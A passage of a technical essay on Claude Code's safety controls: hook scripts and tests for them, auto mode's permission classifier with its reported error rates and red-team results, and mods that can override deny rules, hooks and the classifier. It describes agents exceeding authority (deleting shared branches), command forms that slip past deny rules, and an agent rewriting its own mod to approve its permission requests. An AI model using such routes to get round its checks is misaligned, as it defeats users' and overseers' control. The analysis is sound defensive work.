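Because hooks run reliably, they can also support written instructions. A Claude Code user can register a hook that puts important text back into the model's context after each compaction, the step that lost Summer Yue's instruction to her OpenClaw agent. The model could still fail to follow the text, but the text would be back in its context after compaction.

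Logging is perhaps the best use of hooks, because a logging hook that fails only loses a record and doesn't let a harmful call through. A one-line script can append every shell command to a file. If it runs before each call, the log also includes commands that another hook refused, because Claude Code lets all matching hooks finish. If it runs after each successful call, the log contains only commands that ran. A hook can also record changes to settings files during a session, or block most of them from taking effect, which partly protects the files that define the hooks.

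All these scripts run with the user's full permissions and outside Anthropic's control. A faulty hook could itself delete files, so it deserves the same review as any other program in the project. Teams that keep hooks in the repository can review changes to them with the rest of the code.

### Tests that would catch a broken hook

The `/hooks` menu lists the hooks Claude Code has loaded, which can reveal a settings file in the wrong place. Neither the menu nor the debug log shows that a script works. Since version 2.1.296, the log has recorded how each script on a tool call ended, but without `jq`, the original `block-rm.sh` would exit with status 0, just as it does when it approves a harmless command.

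A better test gives the script a call that it must refuse:

```bash
echo '{"tool_input":{"command":"rm -rf /tmp/build"}}' |
  .claude/hooks/block-rm.sh
echo $?
```

This deletes nothing, because the script only reads the text. With the fail-closed version, the last line should print 2. To simulate a missing `jq`, the user can put `PATH=/none` before the script's name, so that the shell finds no outside programs. The fail-closed version should still return 2, whereas the original script would return 0.

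This tests the script but not the matcher, the settings file or the session. Testing those requires a real tool call from the model. At the start of a session, the user can ask Claude Code to run `rm -rf /tmp/hook-test-no-such-folder`. If the hook works, it blocks the call. If it doesn't, `rm` tries to delete a folder that doesn't exist, which does no harm.

The test should pass only if the hook's own message appears. A refusal alone isn't enough, because it could also come from a deny rule, a permission prompt that nobody was there to answer, or the model declining to try the command. Since Claude Code runs hooks before it checks the rules, a working hook's message appears even if a deny rule covers the same command.

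People will soon forget to test the guard by hand, so a program should do it. A hook at the start of the session could run the test, but it can't stop the session, and it may be in the same settings file as the guard. If Claude Code can't read that file, neither the guard nor its test runs, and the user sees no failed test.

A small launcher program outside Claude Code avoids this problem. It runs the planted call in a short unattended session and starts the real session only if it finds the expected refusal. If any step between the call and the refusal fails, the refusal is missing and the launcher stops. This adds one brief model request per session. The launcher has to use the same folder and machine as the real work. Even then, a hook that passes in the unattended session may not run in an interactive one, because Claude Code holds back hooks there until the user trusts the folder.

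A second planted call should succeed, such as deleting an empty file that the launcher has just created. This test detects a guard that refuses every call. Without it, users might respond to such a guard by switching off all their hooks.

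## Claude Code auto mode: a vendor's classifier against users' approvals and rules

Claude Code used to ask the user to approve or reject each tool call that no hook blocked and no permission rule settled. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, makes most of these decisions by following Anthropic's instructions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plans. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

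Anthropic supported the change with figures on how users had answered prompts and written rules, and with an experiment that gave people and the classifier the same test.

### Rules that match the text of a command

A permission rule names a tool and usually a pattern. `Bash(npm test *)` covers shell commands that begin with `npm test`, and the asterisk stands for any text. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match.

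Claude Code requires more to allow a command than to block it. It runs `npm test && git push` without a prompt only if it can approve both halves, but it blocks the whole command if either half is denied. A deny rule for `rm` also matches `FOO=bar rm -rf tmp/`, which sets a variable first. An allow rule matches a command that starts this way only if Anthropic has listed the variable as safe.

Even so, the same command can take many forms. Anthropic gives the example of `Bash(curl http://github.com/ *)`, a rule meant to limit the download program `curl` to GitHub. It fails to match all of these:

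- `curl -X GET http://github.com/...`, where an option comes before the address
- `curl https://github.com/...`, which uses a different protocol
- `curl -L http://short.example.com/xyz`, a short link that leads to GitHub
- `URL=http://github.com && curl $URL`, where the address is in a variable

When an allow rule fails to match, the user gets an unnecessary prompt, but when a deny rule fails to match, a command the user meant to forbid may run. For example, a deny rule for `Bash(git push *)` doesn't stop `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. This is why Anthropic doesn't treat such rules as a security boundary.

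Allow rules can also match more than the user intended. The development tool command `devbox run` executes whatever command follows it, so the rule `Bash(devbox run *)` also approves `devbox run rm -rf .`. Rules for `npx` and `docker exec` carry the same risk.

Claude Code checks for `rm` and `rmdir` commands aimed at critical folders, such as the user's home directory, and no user's allow rule can approve one that it recognises. The check covers only those two commands, so an approved Python script could still delete the same folder.

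### How users handled the prompts

People who see many similar prompts tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands were probably safe. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they read those more closely. But people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design.

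Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. Anthropic reports these figures, the first two for June 2026:

- 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for the shell by hand.
- 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed whole interpreters with rules such as `Bash(python:*)`.
- 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.
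- 25% of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode.

An interpreter rule is nearly as permissive as allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, 48% of users had in effect allowed every shell command, and almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a dangerous one. If they are shares of rule writers, about 24% of users had in effect allowed every shell command.

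The other two numbers are harder to interpret. Clicking "don't ask again" for `npm test` saves a narrow rule, which can be sensible. The 25% is a share of sessions, not people, and some of those sessions may have run in isolated containers, where Anthropic considers bypassing prompts acceptable.

The argument for user-written checks depends on users applying what they know about their own projects. Many of these rules instead removed a check. They aren't evidence of how well people write hooks, which take more effort and are probably written by more careful users.

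### A classifier in place of the prompt

Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its own agents went too far. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" of a software project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In auto mode, a call like this takes the following path after any hooks have run:

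1. Claude Code applies the permission rules. An allow rule such as `Bash(git push *)` could approve the deletion here, before the classifier reviews it.
2. If no rule matches, Claude Code approves most calls that only read data or edit files in the working directory. Edits to certain sensitive files, such as Claude Code's own settings, still need a review.
3. The deletion is neither, so it goes to the classifier. In the version that Anthropic described in March, a fast first stage answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
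4. If the first stage objects, a second stage receives the same input and reasons before it decides. Here it should block the call, because the request was vague and the deletion can't be undone.
5. Claude Code refuses the call and gives the model a reason, usually just the name of the rule. The model can then try a safer approach or ask the user.

Step 1 would defeat the classifier's purpose for anyone who had allowed all Python commands, so Claude Code suspends the broadest allow rules in auto mode and restores them afterwards. It keeps narrow rules, but an administrator or user can still have the classifier review nearly all shell commands. Anthropic admits that its list of rules to suspend will always be incomplete. Before version 2.1.236, the list omitted rules for the Monitor tool, so if a user had allowed that tool, the classifier didn't review the shell commands it ran. A mod's approval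 can also let an action skip the classifier.

#### What the classifier receives

According to Anthropic, the classifier normally receives the user's messages, the contents of CLAUDE.md and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve a bad call. It also doesn't receive the results of tool calls, so hostile text on a web page can't influence it directly.

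The drawback is that the classifier lacks facts the agent has. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job `abc123`, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that name or invented it. Anthropic has filled some of these gaps. Before a command that would discard unsaved changes in a repository, Claude Code runs `git status` and passes the result to the classifier. Users can fill others with a hook that attaches a note to a tool's result for the classifier to use.

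The classifier also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". This gives a written instruction more force than it had in Summer Yue's case, because a second model checks each reviewed call against it. But compaction can remove the instruction from the classifier's input too. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

#### When the classifier gives no answer

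If the classifier's answer is missing or unreadable, Claude Code denies the call. Auto mode therefore fails closed, whereas hooks fail open by default.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In an unattended run, the blocked action doesn't execute and the agent continues with other work. Anthropic can also switch auto mode off from its servers, and new sessions then fall back to manual prompts.

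#### Rules written in plain English

Users and administrators can adjust the classifier with four lists, which Anthropic calls by these names:

| List | Contents | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `environment` | Descriptions of trusted repositories, domains and storage | Tells the classifier which destinations count as external |
| `hard_deny` | Actions to block always | Neither the user's request nor an exception overrides it |
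| `soft_deny` | Actions to block normally | An exception or a specific request from the user overrides it |
| `allow` | Exceptions | Overrides `soft_deny` only |

The entries are ordinary sentences, so they can express rules that no text pattern could. For example, *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineering manager at Garner Health who told auto mode not to approve messages to other people. But a model has to interpret the sentence, and it may do so differently from how the user meant it.

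A user who adds a rule to one of these lists also has to include the entry `"$defaults"`, or the new list replaces Anthropic's. Someone who adds one `soft_deny` rule without it loses the built-in rules against force pushes (which overwrite shared history), production deployments and much else. Copying Anthropic's rules into the list by hand avoids this at first, but the copy silently goes out of date as Anthropic adds rules. A copy made before version 2.1.257, for instance, lacks the rules that version added against using the host machine's credentials.

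Administrators can add entries that developers can't remove, but a developer's `allow` entry can still override the organisation's `soft_deny`. For firm limits, Anthropic refers administrators to the deny rules in managed settings. Administrators can also turn auto mode off. The classifier ignores these four lists in a project's own settings files, so a downloaded project can't add exceptions through those files.

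### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of tool calls:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls from Anthropic's staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous calls allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Dangerous calls allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

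An action is overeager if the agent is trying to help but exceeds what the user authorised, as with the deleted branches. The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets through more of the dangerous calls.

The 17% amounts to about nine misses. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission for a force push.

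Anthropic judged auto mode to be a substantial improvement for people who bypass all prompts, but arguably a step back for those who check every action carefully.

### One dangerous command, 1,053 testers

To measure how many people check permission prompts carefully, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier.

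The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
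| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. The gain is small because people stopped only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

Fatigue explains only part of this. Testers stopped about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts, but even early in a session they stopped only about 17%. The classifier's rate stayed level throughout. A person who saw only a few prompts a day might do better, but the experiment didn't test this.

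#### What the experiment leaves out

The testers' own projects were not at stake, and developers might read prompts more closely when their own files are at risk. But even if developers stopped four times as many of the commands as the testers did, they would stop 54%, far fewer than the classifier did.

The published results don't include a false-alarm rate, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from March suggests that this classifier is much more selective, but it was measured on different data with an earlier version. The test may also have been easier than real use. The planted commands probably had little to do with the tester's task, so the classifier rarely had to judge whether the user had agreed to an action, which is where most of its misses in March occurred.

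Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and customers get more work out of agents that run for hours without interruption. An independent replication would therefore be useful, though a modest bias couldn't produce a gap of 75 percentage points.

Finally, the experiment had no group protected by hooks or deny rules, so although its results support replacing a tired approver with a classifier, they don't support replacing a well-written hook. The fail-closed `block-rm.sh` from the previous section would have stopped every planted command containing `rm -rf`, however many prompts came before it, but it wouldn't have stopped any of the others. Anthropic's article doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't calculate how a good set of user-written checks would have scored.

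### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as severe if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database, one that real customers depend on.

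Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severely harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference held at every level of severity.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose that 1,000 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions each include six with severe harm. If the systems flag 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode has prevented no severe harm. Anthropic's article doesn't give the numbers needed to rule this out.

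Users also chose their own mode. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode to check each call by hand when he works on production systems. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more severe accidents because the work is more dangerous. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the experiment, although it covers real work.

### Attacks designed to get past it

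Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had worked. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had not received.

On those, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This combined figure slightly overstates the improvement because it includes the attacks Anthropic had worked from. If the unseen set also started at 12%, its new miss rate would be about 8%. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were built to find weaknesses, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

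A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models in auto mode. But with permission prompts bypassed, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded, so the models resisted nearly all attacks even without auto mode.

### A hook that runs the command first

Users had begun building their own versions of auto mode before Anthropic released it. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, was working on a hook that sent each action to a small model, approved the routine 90% and passed the rest to a person over Slack. According to Vorwerck, he dropped the project when auto mode came out. A company that uses auto mode instead of its own hook avoids the maintenance but gives up control over how actions are checked.

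Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested a much more elaborate hook against auto mode. They start with the command `make clean && make`, which tidies a project and rebuilds it. A file called the Makefile determines what the command deletes, so the same command removes only the `build` folder in one project but the source code and its history in another.

Their program, Caper, therefore runs each command before deciding on it:

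1. It saves a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, and holds back the output.
3. It records which files changed, whether the command read any passwords or keys, and whether it tried to contact another computer.
4. It gives a short report of these effects to a model, which compares them with the user's request.
5. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. If not, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

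The researchers ran Caper as a Claude Code hook and compared it with auto mode, using the same model as the agent and the same model as the judge. One benchmark, SABER, has 682 development tasks in which an obvious approach does harm, such as leaking a password. The other, YoloFS-Ext, has 102 tasks in which a tool with a harmless name damages a file, and a safe twin of each task:

| Result | Auto mode | Caper as a hook |
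|---|---:|---:|
| SABER tasks that ended in harm | 14.8% | 10.0% |
| Dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks that ended in harm | 62.7% | 6.9% |
| Safe twins wrongly blocked | 3.9% | 2.0% |

The researchers replaced the model in Anthropic's classifier with one from OpenAI, so these aren't error rates for the deployed version. They also designed both Caper and YoloFS-Ext, whose tasks hide the harm where a text-based check can't find it. SABER, which another team created, is probably the fairer test, and the advantage there was much smaller.

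Still, the results are good evidence that a hook can do better than auto mode's design. The improvement came from giving the judge a report of each command's effects. In the researchers' own agent program, the same judge wrongly blocked 61.8% of the safe twins without the report and 1.0% with it. Anthropic could build this step into Claude Code, but few users could build it themselves. Restoring a snapshot can't recall an email or undo a change on another company's server, so Caper has to keep commands from reaching outside systems while it tests them.

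### The costs of one classifier for everyone

#### Wrongly blocked actions

At the March rate of 0.4%, auto mode would wrongly block about one harmless call in 250. The agent usually finds another way, so most of these blocks lead to a retry, but a long job could have several. Each review also takes time, and on Enterprise plans and API accounts the classifier's separate requests count towards the customer's token usage.

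At Gusto, auto mode has blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026. Anthropic takes this as evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones.

#### Opacity

Anyone can print the classifier's default rules with a single command, and users can review recent denials in Claude Code. But Anthropic hasn't released the source code, so *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access various agent defences leave open, had to measure auto mode from inside Claude Code. It has fewer results for auto mode than for the other defences because calls that the agent declined to make never reached the classifier. When the researchers put the instruction for a call in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call they tried. This fits auto mode's reliance on the user's messages as evidence of consent,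 but it means that a user who pastes in someone else's instructions may be approving them.

Users therefore have to try a command to find out what the classifier will do with it, whereas they can work out in advance what a short hook will do. A debug log can show that Claude Code sent a command for review, and to which model, but not whether the classifier would stop the next dangerous command. Old test results may no longer apply, because the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and now defaults to Sonnet 5. In many sessions, Anthropic's server now does the review instead.

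#### A default that changes for everyone at once

After the August change, Anthropic released version 2.1.283, which extended the default to every plan, except for organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health data. In late October it planned to make auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

Users who had chosen a different default kept it, though some were asked once whether they wanted to switch. The change therefore applied automatically to people who had left manual prompts on, including those who read every prompt. Auto mode is arguably a step back for those who read every prompt, by Anthropic's own reasoning in March. Users who had set Claude Code to bypass all prompts stood to gain the most, but they were switched only if they agreed. Anyone can return to manual prompts with a keystroke or a setting, and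 Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

A shared classifier also exposes its users to the same mistakes. A wording that gets a dangerous command approved for one user may work against every user whose classifier runs on the same model and rules. Attackers can search for such wordings on their own copies of Claude Code. Anthropic can also fix the problem for everyone, but only after learning of it. Users can limit the damage with deny rules, as engineers at Nuro do for recursive deletes such as `rm -rf`.

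## Claude Code mods: extensions that run inside the agent program

Mods are a kind of extension that Anthropic released on 1 October 2026. Anthropic's *Customize Claude Code with mods in TypeScript* describes them as small functions that change how Claude Code works. On some machines, they can overrule deny rules, hooks and the auto mode classifier.

Claude Code loads a mod into its own process and calls the mod's functions directly when certain events occur, such as a new prompt, a tool call or a screen redraw. By contrast, it runs a hook script as a separate program and waits for the result. A mod comes inside an ordinary plugin, whose `hooks.json` file points to the mod's code. According to Anthropic's *Create a mod*, the code can be JavaScript or TypeScript, and mods need Claude Code version 2.1.287 or later.

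Anthropic engineer Alice Poteat had proposed the feature on 3 September as "function hooks". Claude Fast's *Claude Code Function Hooks* reports that she wrote, "the response from the community likely dictates whether this ships or not". Vonk, the blogger whose hook always reports success, found the engine already in a build dated 29 August. By 2 October the proposal had 130 thumbs up and no thumbs down, but the people who follow such discussions are probably keen extension writers, so the vote is weak evidence of what other users wanted.

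### How an event passes through the chain

Vonk had not yet run any mods when he described how they work, and relied on the announcement, the launch guide and the source code. Going by his examples, a mod that refuses `rm -rf` would look roughly like this:

```typescript
export function register(on, options) {
  on("tool.call", { tool: "Bash" }, async ($, e, next) => {
    if (e.command.includes("rm -rf")) {
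      return { deny: "destructive command" };
    }
    return next(e);
  });
}
```

Here `e` is the event, `next` passes it to the next mod in the chain, and `$` contains everything the mod can use, such as files and the network. Suppose the user also has a logging mod, which loads before this guard, and the model asks to run `rm -rf build`:

1. Claude Code creates an event that contains the command and calls the logger's function.
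2. The logger calls `next(e)`, which passes the event to the guard, and waits for the result.
3. The guard finds `rm -rf` and returns a refusal without calling `next`. No later mod receives the event, and the command doesn't run.
4. The logger receives the refusal, records it and returns it to Claude Code.

In this example the logger observes the event and the guard answers it. A mod can also rewrite an event before passing it on, for instance by replacing the command with one that moves `build` to the trash. If every mod passes the event on, it reaches Claude Code's own code, which runs the tool. The result then goes back through the mods in reverse order, and each can change it, for example to remove passwords before the model reads the output.

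### Why load order matters

The mod that loads first gets each event first and the result last. If the logger had loaded after the guard, it would have no record of the refused deletion.

Load order matters more for safety checks. If the guard loads first, a later mod can rewrite a harmless command into one the guard would have refused, and the guard never receives the new version. If the guard loads last, it receives the final version, but an earlier mod can approve a permission request without passing it on, in which case the guard never runs.

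Kubernetes avoids this problem by finishing all edits before the validating step, where webhooks can only refuse. A mod's author can't rely on the mod having a particular place in the chain, because the order depends on what else the user has loaded.

A mod in the first position can also record every call that other mods make. Anthropic presents this as a benefit for companies, which can put their own mod there. On a personal computer, a malicious mod in that position could copy the same information.

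### What a mod can do that a hook script can't

The guard above has fewer ways to break than `block-rm.sh`. Claude Code passes it the event as parsed data, so it doesn't need `jq`. It returns its decision as a value, so a greeting in a shell startup file can't garble it. A mod can also return a result that reports its own failure, if its author writes the code for that. An empty `catch` would hide errors in a mod just as it does in Vonk's script.

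A mod stays loaded for the whole session and keeps its variables, so it could count deletions and refuse the tenth. A hook script starts fresh each time it runs and would have to keep the count in a file. Mods can also change the interface. Pipeline Mag's *Claude Code Mods Can Approve Commands Before the Classifier Sees Them* (2026), an AI-written article that quotes Anthropic's documentation, describes a sample mod called `blast-radius`. The mod holds back an `rm -rf` or a force push and gives the user buttons to proceed or cancel.

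In exchange, the user has to trust the mod with everything Claude Code can access. Vonk points out that `$` supplies functions for files, processes and the network, so a mod can reach them without Node.js, the software that normally gives JavaScript programs access to a computer. Anthropic's launch guide describes a mod as running in "a sandbox of its own", which is true in the sense that the code can't use Node.js itself.

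Deny rules don't restrict those functions. If a user denies `Read(.env)` to keep the passwords in that file away from the model, a mod can still read the file, according to Pipeline Mag. Claude Code's operating-system sandbox doesn't prevent this either, because it covers only shell commands and the processes they start.

### What a mod's approval can override

When Claude Code decides whether a tool call may run, it creates an event called `tool.check`. Mods answer this event after the permission rules and hooks have reached a decision, and a mod's approval can replace that decision. How much it can replace depends on whether the machine has managed settings or the session uses a Team or Enterprise login. Anthropic gives these outcomes for a call that a mod approves:

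| What would happen without the mod | With managed settings or a Team or Enterprise login | With neither |
|---|---|---|
| A deny rule refuses the call | Claude Code still refuses it, unless the organisation has changed this default | The call runs |
| A hook blocks the call | Claude Code still blocks it by default | The call runs |
| An ask rule or a hook requires a prompt | The user still gets the prompt by default | The call runs without a prompt |
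| Claude Code consults an approval program that a developer has connected | Claude Code still consults it by default | The call runs without consulting it |
| The auto mode classifier reviews the call | The call runs without review, unless Claude Code has to consult an approval program | The call runs without review |

A freelancer on the Pro plan might have a deny rule for `rm` and the fail-closed version of `block-rm.sh`, then install a mod that charts how full the model's context is. If the mod also approves every tool call, `rm -rf /tmp/build` runs even though the rule and the script both denied it. For an employee with the same files and a Team login, the rule and the script would both still block the command.

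The freelancer could discover this by asking for the harmless test deletion described earlier, since the command would run. The test wouldn't reveal a mod that approves only certain other commands.

A Team or Enterprise login protects a session only if the session uses it. A developer who has signed in with an Enterprise account may still start a session with an API key or a long-lived token, which is common in automated jobs. If the machine has no managed settings, a mod in that session has as much power as on the freelancer's laptop. A company that relies on logins alone could therefore lose this protection in sessions that nobody is watching.

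#### When the approval skips the classifier

In auto mode, a call that a mod approves skips the classifier, even where deny rules and hooks still apply. This affects many people because auto mode is now the usual default. An organisation's plain-English `hard_deny` list doesn't apply to the call either, because the classifier enforces that list. An organisation that wants a firm limit on mods needs a deny rule or a hook.

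The exception applies to companies that build Claude Code into their own software and connect an approval program. If a mod can't bypass that program, the classifier checks the call first.

#### Limits that apply everywhere

In plan mode, in which the agent prepares a plan before changing anything, a mod can't approve any call that isn't read-only, such as a file edit. Since version 2.1.292, a mod's approval also can't skip the prompt for a tool that needs the user's participation, such as the one for asking the user a question. Mods can change much of the interface but not the permission prompt, so a mod shouldn't be able to make a dangerous command look harmless there.

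### `sec-default`, the mod that protects an organisation's rules

Anthropic protects organisations' rules with a built-in mod called `sec-default`. It loads before all other mods, but only on machines with managed settings or in sessions with a Team or Enterprise login. The first mod in the chain receives the result last, so `sec-default` can restore a refusal that a later mod has turned into an approval.

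`sec-default` keeps the organisation's deny rules and managed settings in force. According to its README, which Vonk quotes, it "adds no policy of its own", so if the organisation has no rule against deleting a database, `sec-default` doesn't supply one. It also doesn't restrict what mods themselves do with files, processes and the network.

`sec-default` is therefore useful mainly against careless mods. A mod's author might want to save users some prompts in their test folders, but write a pattern that also matches their real work folders. `sec-default` limits the damage wherever a rule or hook conflicts with the mod's approval. A malicious mod doesn't need to approve anything, because it can delete or copy files without going through the model.

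During early access, Yuval Fischer of Dash Security built a mod that demonstrates such an attack by intercepting cryptocurrency addresses and swapping them (Pipeline Mag). The malicious code runs inside Claude Code's process, so security software that watches for suspicious separate processes could miss it.

### Built-in features that are also mods

Anthropic now builds some of Claude Code's own features as mods. Vonk found four in its public repository: the `/diff` view, support for AGENTS.md instruction files, telemetry (the usage data Claude Code sends to Anthropic) and `sec-default`. The same release added another, "You should know", in which a second agent watches the session and points out what the user or the main agent might have missed.

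This makes the core harder to distinguish from its extensions. `sec-default` is a built-in control, since Anthropic writes and ships it, but it sits in the same chain as a chart written by a stranger. Anthropic has an incentive to keep the mod interface working, because its own features depend on it. But a mod can also replace a built-in feature, so a user who checks the agent's edits with `/diff` may be relying on whoever wrote the replacement.

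Anthropic can still give its own mods special treatment. The telemetry mod rejects calls from plugins that users install, and `sec-default` always loads first. "You should know" works only when telemetry is on, so people who turned telemetry off for privacy don't get the extra check. A user-written reviewer could work without telemetry.

### How an organisation can lock extensions

Administrators can deliver managed settings from Anthropic's admin console, through device-management software, or as a file on disk, according to Anthropic's *Set up Claude Code for your organization*. They can also set different policies for different groups of developers.

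Some settings work only there. One of them gives the location of the program that enforces the Linux sandbox, so a downloaded project can't substitute a different program. Others are locks that make Claude Code ignore what users have added:

| Lock | What Claude Code ignores | Can users still add restrictions of this kind? |
|---|---|---|
| `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` | Permission rules in all other settings files | No |
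| `allowManagedHooksOnly` | Almost all other hooks | No |
| `allowManagedModsOnly` | Mods that the organisation hasn't supplied | No |
| `allowManagedDomainsOnly` | Network addresses that users allow for sandboxed commands | Yes, they can block more addresses |

The first lock removes users' restrictions along with their permissions. A developer who has denied `rm *` in a personal settings file loses that protection when the employer turns on the lock, even though the line is still in the file. Administrators have good reason to block users' hooks and mods, which can run any code. But a deny rule can't loosen anything, so ignoring it makes machines behave alike without making them safer. The network lock is better designed because it follows the tighten-only rule.

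Mistakes in managed settings can affect a whole organisation, and Claude Code doesn't handle them all the same way. If an entry that hides a credential from sandboxed commands is partly invalid but still has a usable path and mode, Claude Code blocks the credential completely and shows a warning. Before version 2.1.221, it dropped the entry. It still drops an entry whose path or mode it can't interpret, also with a warning, according to Anthropic's settings reference.

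### Who should have the last word?

One argument for this arrangement is that the owner of a machine should control it. A company owns its laptops, so its employees' mods can't override its rules. A freelancer owns their laptop and could delete a deny rule by hand, so a mod they wrote to override that rule takes no control away from anyone.

Such a mod can also make an exception to a deny rule, which allow rules and hooks can't do. The freelancer can deny `rm *` but have the mod let the agent delete `build` after checking that the folder holds only generated files. Google made the opposite choice for Chrome, letting only organisations keep running their own code on network requests.

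The argument is weaker for mods that somebody else wrote. The freelancer agreed only to a chart, but the chart's author now has the final say over deletions. A company may have an administrator who vets mods and a lock that blocks unapproved ones. People working alone usually have neither, and by default a mod can override their deny rules.

Plugins were already dangerous before mods existed, because their hooks could run shell commands with the user's full permissions. Kapner warned in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (August 2026) that most developers install plugins without reading any of the code, and that nobody vets plugins centrally. Mods therefore add little to the risk of file theft. They add more to the risk that someone alters prompts and results unnoticed, or that a well-meaning author writes a mod that approves too much.

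Pluto Security, a security company that tested function hooks, reports four gaps in trust, including silent access to secrets, fake interface elements and missing disclosure of what a mod can do. The command `claude plugin validate` gives users some of this information by listing the events a mod handles and the functions it calls. For example, a mod that only draws a chart has no reason to handle `tool.check`. In early October, Pipeline Mag knew of no malicious mod in circulation. None of its sources measured how many people install mods, so the size of the risk is unknown.

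Anthropic could keep the benefit for owners and reduce the risk by loading `sec-default` for everyone and letting owners switch it off. At present, people working alone have to switch it on themselves. Vonk notes that they can do this by setting up managed settings on their own machines, but few are likely to know this.

### Mods that the agent writes

Users can also ask Claude to write a mod during a session. In the `acceptEdits` and `default` permission modes (`default` is no longer the starting mode on most plans), Claude Code asks before the model creates each of the mod's files. When the model saves the first file, Claude Code also asks whether to enable hot reloading, which loads the session's mods at the end of the turn and reloads them after each later change.

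One approval lasts for the whole session, even if the user closes and resumes it. A user could therefore approve a mod that displays the current Git branch, and the agent could later change it into one that answers permission requests. On a machine without `sec-default`, the agent's own code could then overrule the rules the agent runs under. This clearly fails the reference monitor's second test, that nobody can tamper with the check.

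If the user answers "Not now", the mod's files stay on disk, and the mod loads the next time that session starts unless the user deletes its folder. Mods of this kind don't load in a folder the user hasn't trusted, or in a session that can't show a prompt, so an unattended agent can't extend itself in this way.

A user can turn off a single mod in the `/plugin` menu. The `disableAllHooks` setting stops all mods from loading and also disables the user's own guard scripts.

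### Mods that arrive in an update

A plugin that contained only instructions or a short script when the user installed it can add a mod in its next version. Vonk had eleven plugins from nine marketplaces in early October. He searched each one's `hooks.json` file for the word `modules`, which marks a mod, and found none. Any of the eleven could add one later, as QuickLens added its attack to a Chrome extension that people already had. The search takes one command, but the user would have to repeat it after every update and then read the code of any mod it finds.

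## Plugin4Shell and repository settings: how extensions reach the machine

Plugins like Vonk's eleven usually come from a marketplace, where the user chooses to install them. Extensions can also arrive inside a downloaded project, whose files can include hooks and other settings for the agent. Vendors protect marketplace installs with pinning, which ties a plugin to one reviewed version. For downloaded projects, they use workspace trust, which blocks a project's riskier settings until the user approves the folder. In 2026 researchers found ways to bypass both protections.

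### Pinning a plugin to reviewed code

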